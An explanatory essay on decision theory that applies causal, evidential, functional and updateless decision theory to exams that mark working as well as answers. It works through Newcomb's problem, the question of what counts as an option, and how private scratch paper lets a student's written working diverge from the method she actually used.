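# Decision problems that grade the agent's whole output, not only its final answer

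## Options, payoffs and decision procedures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists work on it largely through decision problems, which are short descriptions of what an agent can do and what it stands to gain or lose. In a standard problem, the agent's reward depends on which option it takes. If an examiner marks the working as well as the answer, the reward also depends on the working, and it is less obvious what the agent has decided.

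Suppose an exam's only question is to multiply 17 by 24. One student writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. Another student writes only 408. An examiner who looks only at answers gives them equal marks, but one who gives credit for sound working gives the first student more.

The students' decisions can be described in two ways. If we say that both decided to answer 408, they made the same decision, and the stricter examiner seems to reward something other than the decision by giving them different marks. We could also say that each student decided what to put on the whole page, in which case they made different decisions and the unequal marks are unsurprising. Everyday usage allows either description, so some terms need to be defined first.

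### The basic vocabulary

An option is something the agent can bring about by deciding to. Writing "408" is an option for both students, but passing the exam is not, because that also depends on the examiner. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. Payoffs are marks in an exam and dollars in most of the puzzles below, where the agent is assumed to care only about money. The script is everything a student hands in, including both the working and the answer. A marking rule is a function that assigns payoffs to scripts, to answers alone, or to something else about the student.

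Agents rarely know for certain what an option will lead to, so decision theorists compare options by expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, because she doesn't enjoy studying. Failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

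She can also talk herself out of studying with a bad argument. She will either pass or fail, and studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she does better not to study. The payoffs seem to support this, since 5 is better than 1 and −2 is better than −8. The mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains with a nearly identical student, is to forget that studying raises the probability of passing. One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a good guide only if the state of the world does not depend on the choice. Much of the disagreement between the theories below is about what it takes for a state to depend on a choice, and Schwarz remarks that each of the two older camps accuses the other of making something like this student's mistake.

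A decision procedure is the method by which an agent gets from the description of a situation to an output. Different procedures can produce the same output. When asked for 17 × 24, the student who wrote only "408" may have done in her head exactly what the other student did on paper, or she may have remembered the answer or guessed. An examiner normally sees the question and the answer but not the method. The steps a student writes in the script may record the method faithfully, but the student with the tidy multiplication could have copied 408 from a neighbour and added the steps afterwards.

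A decision theory similarly differs from a decision procedure. A theory can serve merely as a standard that ranks options, regardless of how the agent reasoned, or as a recipe for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that one can read their formula for evidential decision theory either as a constraint on how an agent values its acts or as an algorithm that a person could follow and a programmer could build into a machine. When decision theorists talk of "a CDT agent" or "an FDT agent", they usually mean one that uses the theory as a recipe.

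### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. She has an excellent record, she has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

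| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The details vary slightly by author. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) reports that in Nozick's version both boxes were opaque and the predictor's accuracy was not given as a number. The calculations below use Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 99%.

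Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If the probability that the box is full is *q*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. A good predictor will have predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent typically leaves with $1,000.

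Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the option with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's choosing it. Choosing one box is strong evidence that the predictor forecast one box. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy on both kinds of agent is above 50.05%.

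Defenders of CDT know that one-boxers end up richer, but they still recommend taking both boxes. They reply, as Schwarz explains, that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. The one-boxer with a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. Suppose a friend has looked inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent may as well take both without waiting for the signal. Evidential theorists, however, point to the long line of past players and ask whether the agent would rather join the one-boxers or the two-boxers. Schwarz reports that after more than fifty years of debate, no consensus is in sight.

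The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position that lets a causal decision theorist defend two-boxing while conceding that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her forecast. The disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box, but the act of one-boxing remains irrational once the boxes are on the table. This position depends on treating the disposition and the act as different objects of choice. So in Newcomb's problem, as in the exam, it matters what counts as the agent's choice.

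Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the agent's procedure yields "one box", an accurate model of that procedure yielded "one box" yesterday. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the FDT agent takes one box.

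FDT is not simply EDT under another name, and a medical story separates them. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy smoking wonders whether to do it. On the simple form of EDT she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so it does not vary with what the agent's procedure puts out, whereas the predictor's forecast does. (Some evidential theorists deny that their theory has this result. The agent can already feel whether she craves a cigarette, they say, and acting on the craving tells her nothing further about the lesion.)

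FDT's weak point is that, to weigh two-boxing, the agent must suppose that a fixed mathematical function returned something it does not return, which is a bit like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory general account of such suppositions, and their formula takes a map of what depends on what as an input. This does little harm in Newcomb's problem, because the story supplies the link between choice and forecast. They favour the theory mostly for its results. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, a critic of the theory, says its driving intuition is that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

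Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates choices from the agent's standpoint before it made any observations. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program that receives an input string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string to return. In the later version that McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the program first scores every policy, meaning every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and then returns the output that the best policy prescribes for the input it received. In Dai's example of Counterfactual Mugging, an agent with $100 faces a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays out $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying leaves the agent with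 either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while the policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying only loses the agent $100. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The UDT agent pays because paying is the policy with the higher average. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses among policies, though they work with single acts because the problems in their paper have the same answers either way.

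### A problem as a program that calls the agent

If the agent is a program, the situation it faces can be one too. Slepnev (2011), in *A Model of UDT with a Halting Oracle*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a program U that calls the agent's program A. The agent returns 1 to take the opaque box alone and 2 to take both. With new comments, the code runs:

```python
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    # First call to A: the prediction
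    box2 = 1000000 if (A() == 1) else 0
    # Second call to A: the actual choice
    return box2 if (A() == 1) else (box1 + box2)
```

If A returns 1, the first call puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, the second call takes only that box, and U returns 1,000,000. If A returns 2, the first call leaves the opaque box empty, the second call takes both boxes, and U returns 1,000. Since both calls run the same program with the same result, the predictor in this version never errs, and no agent can obtain the $1,001,000 or the $0 in the payoff table.

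The agent may read the source code of U, but it cannot find out what to do by running U, because U would call A, which would run U again, without end. It has to reason about the code instead. The reasoning here is short, because the text of U is enough to work out that 1 leads to $1,000,000 and 2 leads to $1,000.

The theories agree on what the program returns but differ on which parts of it the agent should treat as open when it deliberates. A CDT agent treats the second call as its act and the contents of `box2` as already fixed, so adding `box1` is always worth another $1,000. An FDT or UDT agent notices that both lines call the same procedure, so it considers what happens if both calls return 1 or both return 2.

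The code also separates the question, which is the text of U, from the answer, which is the number A returns, and the method, which is the code inside A. U never reads the code inside A. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Offered "both boxes" or "one box", it takes both, and U pays it $1,000, the same amount it pays a CDT agent that made the same choice by careful causal reasoning. Another program could inspect the agent's source code and pay the careful reasoner more, but people disagree about whether that would be a fair test of the two agents.

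Dai's agent returns a string, so A doesn't have to return a 1 or a 2. The string can contain a page of multiplication as well as "408".

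## Treating the whole script as the decision

Some teachers of decision theory publish their marking rules. In spring 2013, students on the Paradox and Infinity course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology answered nine questions on Newcomb's problem in MIT's *Problem Set 2*. The first five questions earned marks for both the right answer and a proper justification. Question 5 asked what EDT recommends when the open box holds $10, the closed box holds a million dollars or nothing, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The right answer is one-boxing, because its expected value is $800,000 and that of two-boxing is $200,010. Question 6 asked what the student thought the right choice was, regardless of EDT. For this and the remaining questions, only the reasons counted, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer could both earn all five marks.

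In the first part of MIT's *Problem Set 5* (2019), only the answer counts. A friendly predictor, 90% reliable, has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects the student to choose. The expected value of choosing the left box is $90 by the evidential calculation, and $50 by the causal one if the student thinks herself equally likely to choose either box. In the second part, the student must also justify her numbers. Both years' rules give no credit to an answer of more than 150 words, even if it is correct.

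Other examiners weigh the work and the final answer differently. Under the University of Illinois' *Grading Rules*, an answer with no work or explanation gets no points, and a student who guesses should admit it and then verify the guess. PQ Magazine, which covers accountancy exams, describes an "own figure rule" under which a candidate can earn full marks for applying the correct method to an incorrect figure.

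### Marks as a function of the script

We can write a script as a pair (*w*, *a*) of working and answer, and its marks as *G*(*w*, *a*). Answer-only marking is the special case in which *G* does not depend on *w*. MIT's question 6 is close to the opposite case, since neither answer earns any marks by itself.

Suppose a correct answer earns 4 marks, and the working earns 6 marks if it shows the method the class was taught. (The numbers in this and later exam examples are illustrations only.) One student finds the taught method long and often slips, so she gets the right answer with it only 60% of the time. She also knows a shortcut that gives her the right answer 95% of the time but earns nothing for working. She has no scratch paper, so the examiner will see whichever method she uses.

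The expected mark is 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4 for the approved method and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 for the shortcut. If the answer alone earned all 10 marks, the expected mark would be 6.0 for the approved method and 9.5 for the shortcut.

| | Chance of a right answer | Expected marks: working 6, answer 4 | Expected marks: answer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved method | 60% | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Shortcut | 95% | 3.8 | 9.5 |

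The marking rule reverses the best choice, although the student's abilities are the same in both columns. The reversal does not require a 6 to 4 split. If the working earns *m* marks out of 10, the approved method is worth 6 + 0.4*m* and the shortcut 9.5 − 0.95*m*, so the approved method is better when *m* is more than about 2.6.

The student is choosing between whole scripts. Under the stricter examiner, a script with the approved working and a wrong answer earns 6 marks, while one with the shortcut and a right answer earns 4. So it is sensible for her to use the approved working, even though it is more likely to give her a wrong answer. Her choice would look perverse if we thought of her as choosing only an answer.

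Treating the whole script as the decision changes the decision problem but requires no new decision theory. The essay *coherent care* defines a "decision-point" as an agent's subjective state together with a set of available actions. A theory such as CDT or EDT takes that set as given and ranks the actions in it. If the set contains scripts instead of answers, the theory ranks the scripts by the same formula.

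### Why "the correct script" is not an option

The student can choose what to write, but she can't choose whether the answer is right. So she can't simply decide to write the approved working followed by the right answer, even though that script would earn the most marks.

Suppose she hesitates between 408 and 418 for 17 × 24, and is 70% confident of 408. With the approved working above it, 408 has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 marks, and 418 has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. If "write the correct script" were also an option, its expected value would be 10, because she can't get the answer wrong if she writes the correct script. That option would rank first in almost any exam, but it would never be useful advice.

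*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) traces this kind of mistake to options that contain information the agent lacks. Suppose someone finds a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so eating one would be eating a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" is listed as an option, the calculation leaves out the danger of poisoning, because the probability of swallowing a tutsan berry, given that one eats a blueberry, is about zero. The option could then come out best even for someone who is nearly sure that the berries are poisonous. This happens under both CDT and EDT. The proper option is "eat a berry from this shrub", which leaves open what kind of berry it is, just as "write 408" leaves open whether 408 is right.

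In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes an agent who is uncertain about her own abilities. Jane, a hiker, reaches a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can ford it, and fording it would be the best thing she could do, but she seriously doubts that she would get across. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. Fording a creek means reaching the other side, so the expected value of fording leaves out what would happen if she tried and failed, which is what worries her. The option "Solve the problem correctly" has the same defect, since the student may try and fail.

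Schwarz shows that we can't fix this just by allowing only options that the agent is certain she can carry out. Suppose there are two berries, and you know that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. You can be certain that some decision open to you would result in your eating the blueberry, yet you can't simply decide to eat it. The student is in the same position if she knows that the answer is either 408 or 418. She can write either number, so she can be certain that one of the scripts available to her is correct. Schwarz considers a stricter requirement, that the agent could rationally become certain of a proposition merely by making a decision. "I will write 408" roughly meets this requirement, but "I will write the correct answer" does not.

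It only roughly passes, because the pen might run dry. Hedden allows for such accidents by defining an agent's options as the decisions she can make now, so the student's option is, strictly, deciding to write 408. Mullen (2018) defends a similar account, in which an agent's options are typically decisions she is certain she can make. Schwarz objects that people can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. This dispute matters a lot for a general theory of options but very little in an exam hall, where a student can usually count on writing the number she has decided to write.

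Schwarz also describes an older approach, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, that represents an option as a function from states of the world to outcomes. The approved working with 408 gives 10 marks in the state where 408 is right and 6 in the state where 418 is right. If the student writes 418 instead, the marks are reversed. A function that gives 10 marks in both states can be defined, but no page the student could hand in corresponds to it.

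### How much detail an option needs

So an option should leave out whatever the agent is unsure of, but this does not settle how much to include. Neither "answer 408" nor "write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then 408" contains anything the student is unsure of, so we still need a reason to treat the longer description as the student's option.

Philosophers have written less about this than one might expect. In *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, Schwarz complains that theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options without asking how the set arises. Two of the conditions he proposes bear on the script. His Cover condition requires that for anything the agent can make true, there is some option on the list whose choice would make it true. A list that contains only answers fails this, because the student can write 408 with or without working, and choosing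 the bare option "408" cannot lead to both. His Maximality condition removes any option that another option entails. Once the scripts are on the list, it removes "answer 408", since every script that ends in 408 entails it. Schwarz does not claim to have proved these conditions, only that they are attractive and fit together well.

The philosopher David Lewis held a similar view, in a passage that Hedden quotes. He took an agent's options to be the most detailed specifications of his present action over which he has control. The student controls her working as well as her answer, so on this view a full description of her option includes both.

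Taken literally, though, this requires far too much detail. Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind by choosing among thousands of slightly different joint positions, none of which he could describe. A student similarly has some control over the slant of every 4 she writes. *Options must be external* seems to allow options of this kind, since it treats options as exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. A script would then be a complete series of pen strokes.

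If a student cares only about her marks, we don't need to distinguish every possible page. We can treat two pages as one option if they would certainly earn the same marks. This lets us ignore the slant of the 4s unless the examiner gives marks for neatness, but not the working if it earns marks. When only the answer is marked, it does no harm to say that two students with different working "both answered 408".

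### When the problem reduces to a choice of answer

Even when the working counts, we can sometimes get back to a choice between answers. For each answer *a*, find the working that would earn the most marks alongside it, and call the resulting total *V*(*a*):

*V*(*a*) = max over *w* of *G*(*w*, *a*)

The student can then pick the answer with the highest *V* and write the best working above it. She will do as well as if she had compared all the scripts, because the best script overall is also the best of those that end in the same answer.

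If the examiner gives 6 marks for the approved working and 4 for a correct answer, *V* is 10 for the right answer and 6 for a wrong one. The 4-mark gap would be the same if the examiner ignored the working, because the two components are added and every answer can collect the same 6 marks for working.

The total mark isn't always the sum of separate marks for the working and the answer. Suppose a student slips and writes 17 × 20 = 350, then correctly writes 17 × 4 = 68. Her two figures sum to 418. Under the own figure rule, she can earn a mark for adding them correctly, but only if she writes 418. If she remembers that the answer is 408 and writes that instead, she gets the mark for the answer but loses the mark for the addition. Which answer is better for her therefore depends on the lines above it. The formula for *V* allows for this because it uses the best working for each answer separately.

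*V*(*a*) is the value of the best script that gives answer *a*, which can be higher than the expected value of giving *a*. Suppose that 408 is right, and that when the student gives this answer, she shows the approved working half the time and no working the other half. Her expected mark if she answers 408 is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, although *V*(408) is 10. The option "408, with some working or other" is a disjunction of more specific options, and EDT values it at their average. That average equals the maximum only if every script she might actually write earns the maximum. In a footnote, Schwarz cites an argument by Howard Sobel that such disjunctive options are harmless in EDT for this sort of reason but can cause trouble in CDT.

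The reduction works only if the student can attach any working to any answer without losing anything by it. The student with the shortcut can't do this, because to put the shortcut's answer below the approved working, she would have to run the shortcut somewhere the examiner can't see, and she has no scratch paper. Writing out the approved working also takes time. If it took so long that she lost 7 marks on the next question, a correct answer with full working would be worth 10 − 7 = 3 marks to her, less than the 4 she would get for the answer alone.

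We could repair the formula by subtracting such costs and counting only the working that the student can write. But *V* would then depend on the student as well as the marking rule, so two students with the same examiner could have different values of *V* for the same answer. In MIT's question 6, some 150-word case for one-boxing would presumably earn all five marks, and so would one for two-boxing. If *w* ranges over every possible text, *V* is therefore 5 for both answers and gives no guidance. But a student who can write a five-mark case for two-boxing and only a three-mark case for one-boxing has a clear reason to answer "two-box".

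### Choosing a script at once or line by line

When the reduction isn't available, the student has a long list of scripts to choose from. If the working has three lines with four possible entries each, and there are two possible answers, the list has 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 scripts, compared with two options under answer-only marking. With ten lines of working, it has 2,097,152. For a 150-word essay, a vocabulary of only a thousand words gives 10<sup>450</sup> possible strings, though most of them are gibberish.

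No student compares all of these, and a decision theory need not require her to. Schwarz argues that decision theory identifies the options that best fit an agent's goals and information, whatever goes through her mind as she chooses. But she still has to produce the script, and she normally writes it one line at a time, choosing from only four entries for each line and two answers at the end.

She can reach the best script this way if she judges each entry by the best complete script that it leaves open. In the example with 128 scripts, she works backwards. For each of the 64 ways of filling in the three lines, she finds the better answer. For each of the 16 ways of filling in the first two lines, she uses those results to find the best third line, and so on back to the first line. She makes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 small choices and, apart from ties, reaches the same script as she would by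 comparing all 128 at once.

In general, she must not judge each line only by the marks it earns on its own. Suppose the first line could be a rough estimate, "about 400", which earns one mark but leads nowhere, or "17 × 20 = 340", which earns nothing until the later lines complete the method and then earns six. A student who always takes the next available mark will write the estimate. This habit can fail because, under the own figure rule, whether a later line is right depends on the figures above it. If every line earned its marks independently, she could score the 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 possible entries separately and choose the best one for each line.

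Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, use online shops to study the general question of when a person's choices look as if she had ranked the whole set of options, even though she never has the whole set in front of her. A shopper looking for a hard drive, for example, sees ten products on a page and has to click to see the next ten. They prove that her choices will look this way if her procedure has two properties. It divides and conquers, settling smaller choices first and then combining the results, and at each step it satisfies a weak condition that irrelevant alternatives don't affect her choice. A student could divide and conquer by sorting the 128 scripts into four groups of 32 according to their first line, finding the best script in each group, and comparing the four winners, whereas the student who grabs the estimate never compares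 the scripts within a group.

Writing also takes time, so when the student begins, she may not be able to settle what she will do at the third line. *What Are Our Options?* argues that an agent's options at a given time are the actions, or sets of actions, that she can secure at that time. These would include a whole script if she can ensure at the start that she will complete it. On Hedden's stricter view, only momentary decisions are rational or irrational, and sequences of actions spread over time are neither. The student can rationally decide on a script, but writing it takes a series of further decisions.

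These views amount to much the same thing for a student who sticks to her plans, but they differ for one who panics. Suppose she knows she has a 60% chance of abandoning the approved method halfway and getting nothing. Starting it is then worth 0.4 × 8.4 = 3.36 marks, so the shortcut, at 3.8, is better. Giving her "write out the approved method in full" as an option would repeat the mistake about Jane and the creek. With these marks, she should start the approved method only if her chance of finishing it is above about 45%.

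Writing line by line also has an advantage, because the student learns as she goes. Once she has written 340 and 68, she can see what to add. To fix every symbol before starting, she would need to know the answer already. So "use the approved method" is, strictly speaking, a plan for producing a script, with instructions for what to write next given what she has worked out so far. UDT's policies have the same structure. A student without scratch paper usually has to choose between plans, even though the examiner marks only the resulting script.

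### Why the theories agree when marks follow reading

The decision theories can still agree when the options are whole scripts. Suppose the examiner marks the finished script by a rule that the student knows. She may be unsure which answer is right, but she has a probability for each possibility. Under CDT, she weights the marks a script would earn in each case by these probabilities, since writing the script has no effect on which answer is right. Under EDT, she uses the probabilities conditional on her writing the script, which are the same if her choice gives her no new evidence about the right answer. Under FDT, she considers what would follow if her decision procedure produced that script. The examiner would mark that script by the same rule, so the calculation is again the same.

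Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition in general form. The three theories agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it, leaving aside the agent's own decision procedure, on which the act depends. If we write *M* for marks and *s* for a script, and use "do" for setting something by intervention while leaving alone whatever it doesn't affect, then

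E[*M* | *s*] = E[*M* | do(*s*)] = E[*M* | do(procedure outputs *s*)]

The left expression is EDT's, the middle one is CDT's, and the right one is FDT's. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that can only move in four directions or suck up dirt. Even EDT works well for this robot, because its model associates its actions only with their ordinary results. The same is true of a student whose script affects only her marks.

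This holds even if the examiner rewards an argument for a theory that the writer rejects. Suppose an examiner favours one-boxing and gives five marks for a good argument for it, but only two for an equally good argument for two-boxing. According to CDT, a convinced causal decision theorist sitting the exam should argue for one-boxing, because doing so will cause her to get three more marks. Followers of EDT and FDT should write the same thing by their own theories, since they face the same choice between five marks and two. She can argue for one-boxing without being inconsistent because what to write about the boxes is a separate decision from which boxes to take. If someone offered her Newcomb's problem after the exam, she would take both.

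The examiner therefore learns little about what she believes. Some marking rules do better. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students give a probability for each answer and are scored so that their best strategy is to report what they believe. One such rule deducts the square of the student's error. If she is 70% confident of 408 and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain, her expected penalty rises to 0.30. This works for questions with a known answer, but an examiner has no comparable check on a student's sincerity about Newcomb's problem.

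The student might care about something besides marks. The essay *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student, "Larry", who admitted that guessing would raise his expected score but refused to guess because he thought a test should measure what he knew. If our causal decision theorist dislikes arguing for one-boxing enough to give up four marks to avoid it, the favoured essay is worth only 5 − 4 = 1 to her, and she should defend two-boxing for 2. The three theories still agree here, because they all work from the same payoffs.

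More importantly, the choice of script should provide no new evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps because a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead, she would just be poorer. A strong student could make a similar mistake about herself, reasoning that if she wrote 418, she would probably have checked it, so it would probably be right. EDT would then overrate 418. The agreement between the theories assumes that she has already taken account of her evidence about the sum, so that writing an answer gives her no further evidence about it.

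Marks can also depend on someone else's script. Question 8 in the 2013 problem set puts the student in a prisoner's dilemma with her clone, who will very probably think as she does. In an exam version, two students who reason alike get 5 marks each if their working is equally long, but if one writes more, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. The extra writing is a nuisance equivalent to losing 1 mark. Writing more is better whatever the other student does, since it gives a net 6 instead of 5 if she writes little, and 4 instead of 2 if she writes a lot. CDT therefore recommends the longer script, which leaves both students with a net 4, while EDT and FDT recommend the shorter one, which leaves both with 5. The examiner reads both scripts before awarding any marks, but each student's choice is correlated with the other's without causing it. The same can happen when an examiner awards marks based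 on a forecast of the script.

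## Planning the visible working on scratch paper

The student with the shortcut had no scratch paper, so the examiner saw whichever method she used. Most students can do some thinking that the examiner never sees, either in rough or in their heads. This leads to an objection to treating the whole script as the decision:

1. If the student's decision is the whole script, she must choose her working before she writes it.
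2. Choosing the working takes reasoning, such as comparing the marks that different scripts would earn.
3. She does this reasoning before she writes the script, so the script does not show it.
4. The working is therefore a product of her reasoning and not a record of it.

An examiner who marks the working usually hopes to reward good reasoning. If the argument is right, the marks go to good writing instead.

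However, step 3 shows only that the script leaves out the student's reasons for choosing it. Suppose she decides in her head to use the approved method and then carries it out on the page. Her script leaves out why she picked that method, but it still accurately records how she multiplied 17 by 24. It would misrepresent how she found the answer only if she had found it some other way, which scratch paper makes possible.

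### What the scratch paper is worth

In the earlier illustration, the working earned 6 marks and a right answer earned 4. The student's best plan without scratch paper was the approved method, which gave an expected mark of 8.4. If she has scratch paper, she can use it to find the answer by the shortcut, which is right 95% of the time, and then write out approved working that ends in that answer. Her expected mark is then 6 + 0.95 × 4 = 9.8.

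The scratch paper therefore gains her 1.4 marks on average, because the shortcut is right 35 percentage points more often and a right answer is worth 4 marks. The 6 marks for working don't add to the gain, since she would have earned them with the approved method anyway. But running the shortcut as well as writing out the approved working takes extra time. She should use the scratch paper only if that time would earn her less than 1.4 marks on another question.

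The gain depends on how the examiner splits the marks between the working and the answer. If the working earns *m* marks out of 10, the planned script is worth *m* + 0.95(10 − *m*), which is 0.35(10 − *m*) more than the approved method and *m* more than the shortcut. Without scratch paper she would use the better of those two methods, so her gain is the smaller of the two differences. It is 1 mark when *m* is 1, peaks at about 2.6 marks when *m* is about 2.6, and falls to 0.35 marks when *m* is 9. An examiner can remove most of the gain from private planning by giving almost all the marks to the working, but then hardly any marks depend on getting the answer right.

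After planning a script, the student still has to write it out. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally adopt in advance, if she were sure to follow them, from plans that she could rationally carry out when the time came. In this exam the two kinds of plan are the same, because copying out the script doesn't change what any line will earn. The script that looked best on the scratch paper still looks best as the student writes it. If she notices a slip while copying, she can correct it.

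### When the answer does not help with the working

The figure of 9.8 is based on the assumption that once the student has the answer, she can write working that earns all 6 marks. This is plausible for 17 × 24, because she can write 17 × 20 = 340, then subtract 340 from 408 on the scratch paper to get the 68 she needs for the other line, without multiplying 17 by 4.

Knowing the answer helps much less with some other questions. Suppose an exam asks whether 8,051 is prime and, if it isn't, gives marks for showing two factors. A student who overhears that it isn't prime still has to find the factors. If she tries the primes in order, she will reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt and can then write 8,051 = 83 × 97. That line proves that somebody found the factors, but not that she tried the primes in order, since she may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7².

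In intermediate cases, the student who already has the answer writes good working with probability *r* and otherwise gets nothing for working. The planned script is then worth 6*r* + 3.8, which exceeds 8.4 only if *r* is above about 77%.

Or perhaps she can't produce the approved working without carrying out the approved method, so she ends up with two answers, one from each method. Suppose also that the examiner gives the 6 marks for working only if the answer follows from it. If her two answers differ, she should hand in the approved method's answer, because consistent working earns 6 marks and a right answer without it earns only 4. She would have written the same script without the shortcut, so the gain of 1.4 marks disappears.

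She can still use the shortcut to notice a slip. If the two methods go wrong independently, the shortcut is right and the approved method wrong 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of the time. If she then finds the slip in half of these cases, she gains 0.19 × 4 = 0.76 marks on average. Her working is then a true record of her calculation, which she checked on the scratch paper. So step 4 of the argument describes well only those exams in which students can easily work backwards from the answer.

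### Collecting the scratch paper

The obvious remedy is for the examiner to collect and mark the scratch paper too, which makes it part of the script. The effect depends on the marking rule. If the examiner gives 6 marks for approved working wherever it appears and ignores everything else, the student still gets 9.8. If the examiner deducts *p* marks for using the shortcut, the student gets 9.8 − *p*. Ignoring the value of her time, she will keep writing the shortcut down as long as *p* is less than 1.4, and stop if it is more.

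She may not stop using it, however. Scratch paper here means any place where she can think before writing without the examiner seeing, so it includes her head. The figure of 8.4 assumed that the shortcut was too long to do there. If she can do it mentally and is right 80% of the time, then writing approved working that ends in her answer earns her an expected 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 marks. The mental shortcut earns more on average than the approved method whenever it is right more than 60% of the time, again ignoring the extra effort.

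| Arrangement | Student's best plan | Expected marks |
|---|---|---|
| No scratch paper, and the shortcut is too long to do mentally | Approved method in the script | 8.4 |
| Private scratch paper | Shortcut on the scratch paper, then approved working | 9.8, less the cost of planning |
| The examiner collects the paper and penalises the shortcut heavily, but she can do it mentally with 80% accuracy | Shortcut in her head, then approved working | 9.2, less the cost of planning |

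Collecting the paper moves the planning to a place where the student does it less well. With no penalty for the shortcut, the examiner would at least have learned how she found the answer. The penalty gives her a reason to hide it. (Whether private scratch paper makes an exam unfair is a separate question, although under the definition in *coherent care*, a decision problem can use a procedure's output but can't read its source code.)

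### If the examiner could mark every thought

A student might have no private thoughts, so that everything she thinks appears in the script. If the whole script is her decision, she must choose her thoughts as well as her answer. Choosing them takes more thought, which the examiner also marks, so she must choose that too. It seems that either some of her thinking always goes unmarked or she never starts.

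The regress stops at a first thought, because the student has limited time and every thought takes up some of it. Nothing came before that thought, so she did not choose it by comparing it with alternatives. If the examiner marks every thought, no planning stage is hidden, but the script begins with a step she did not deliberate about.

She can still have chosen that step, even though writing a line without considering any others may seem like a reflex. A student with private scratch paper doesn't deliberate about her first private thought either, so if choosing required deliberating first, nobody would ever choose anything.

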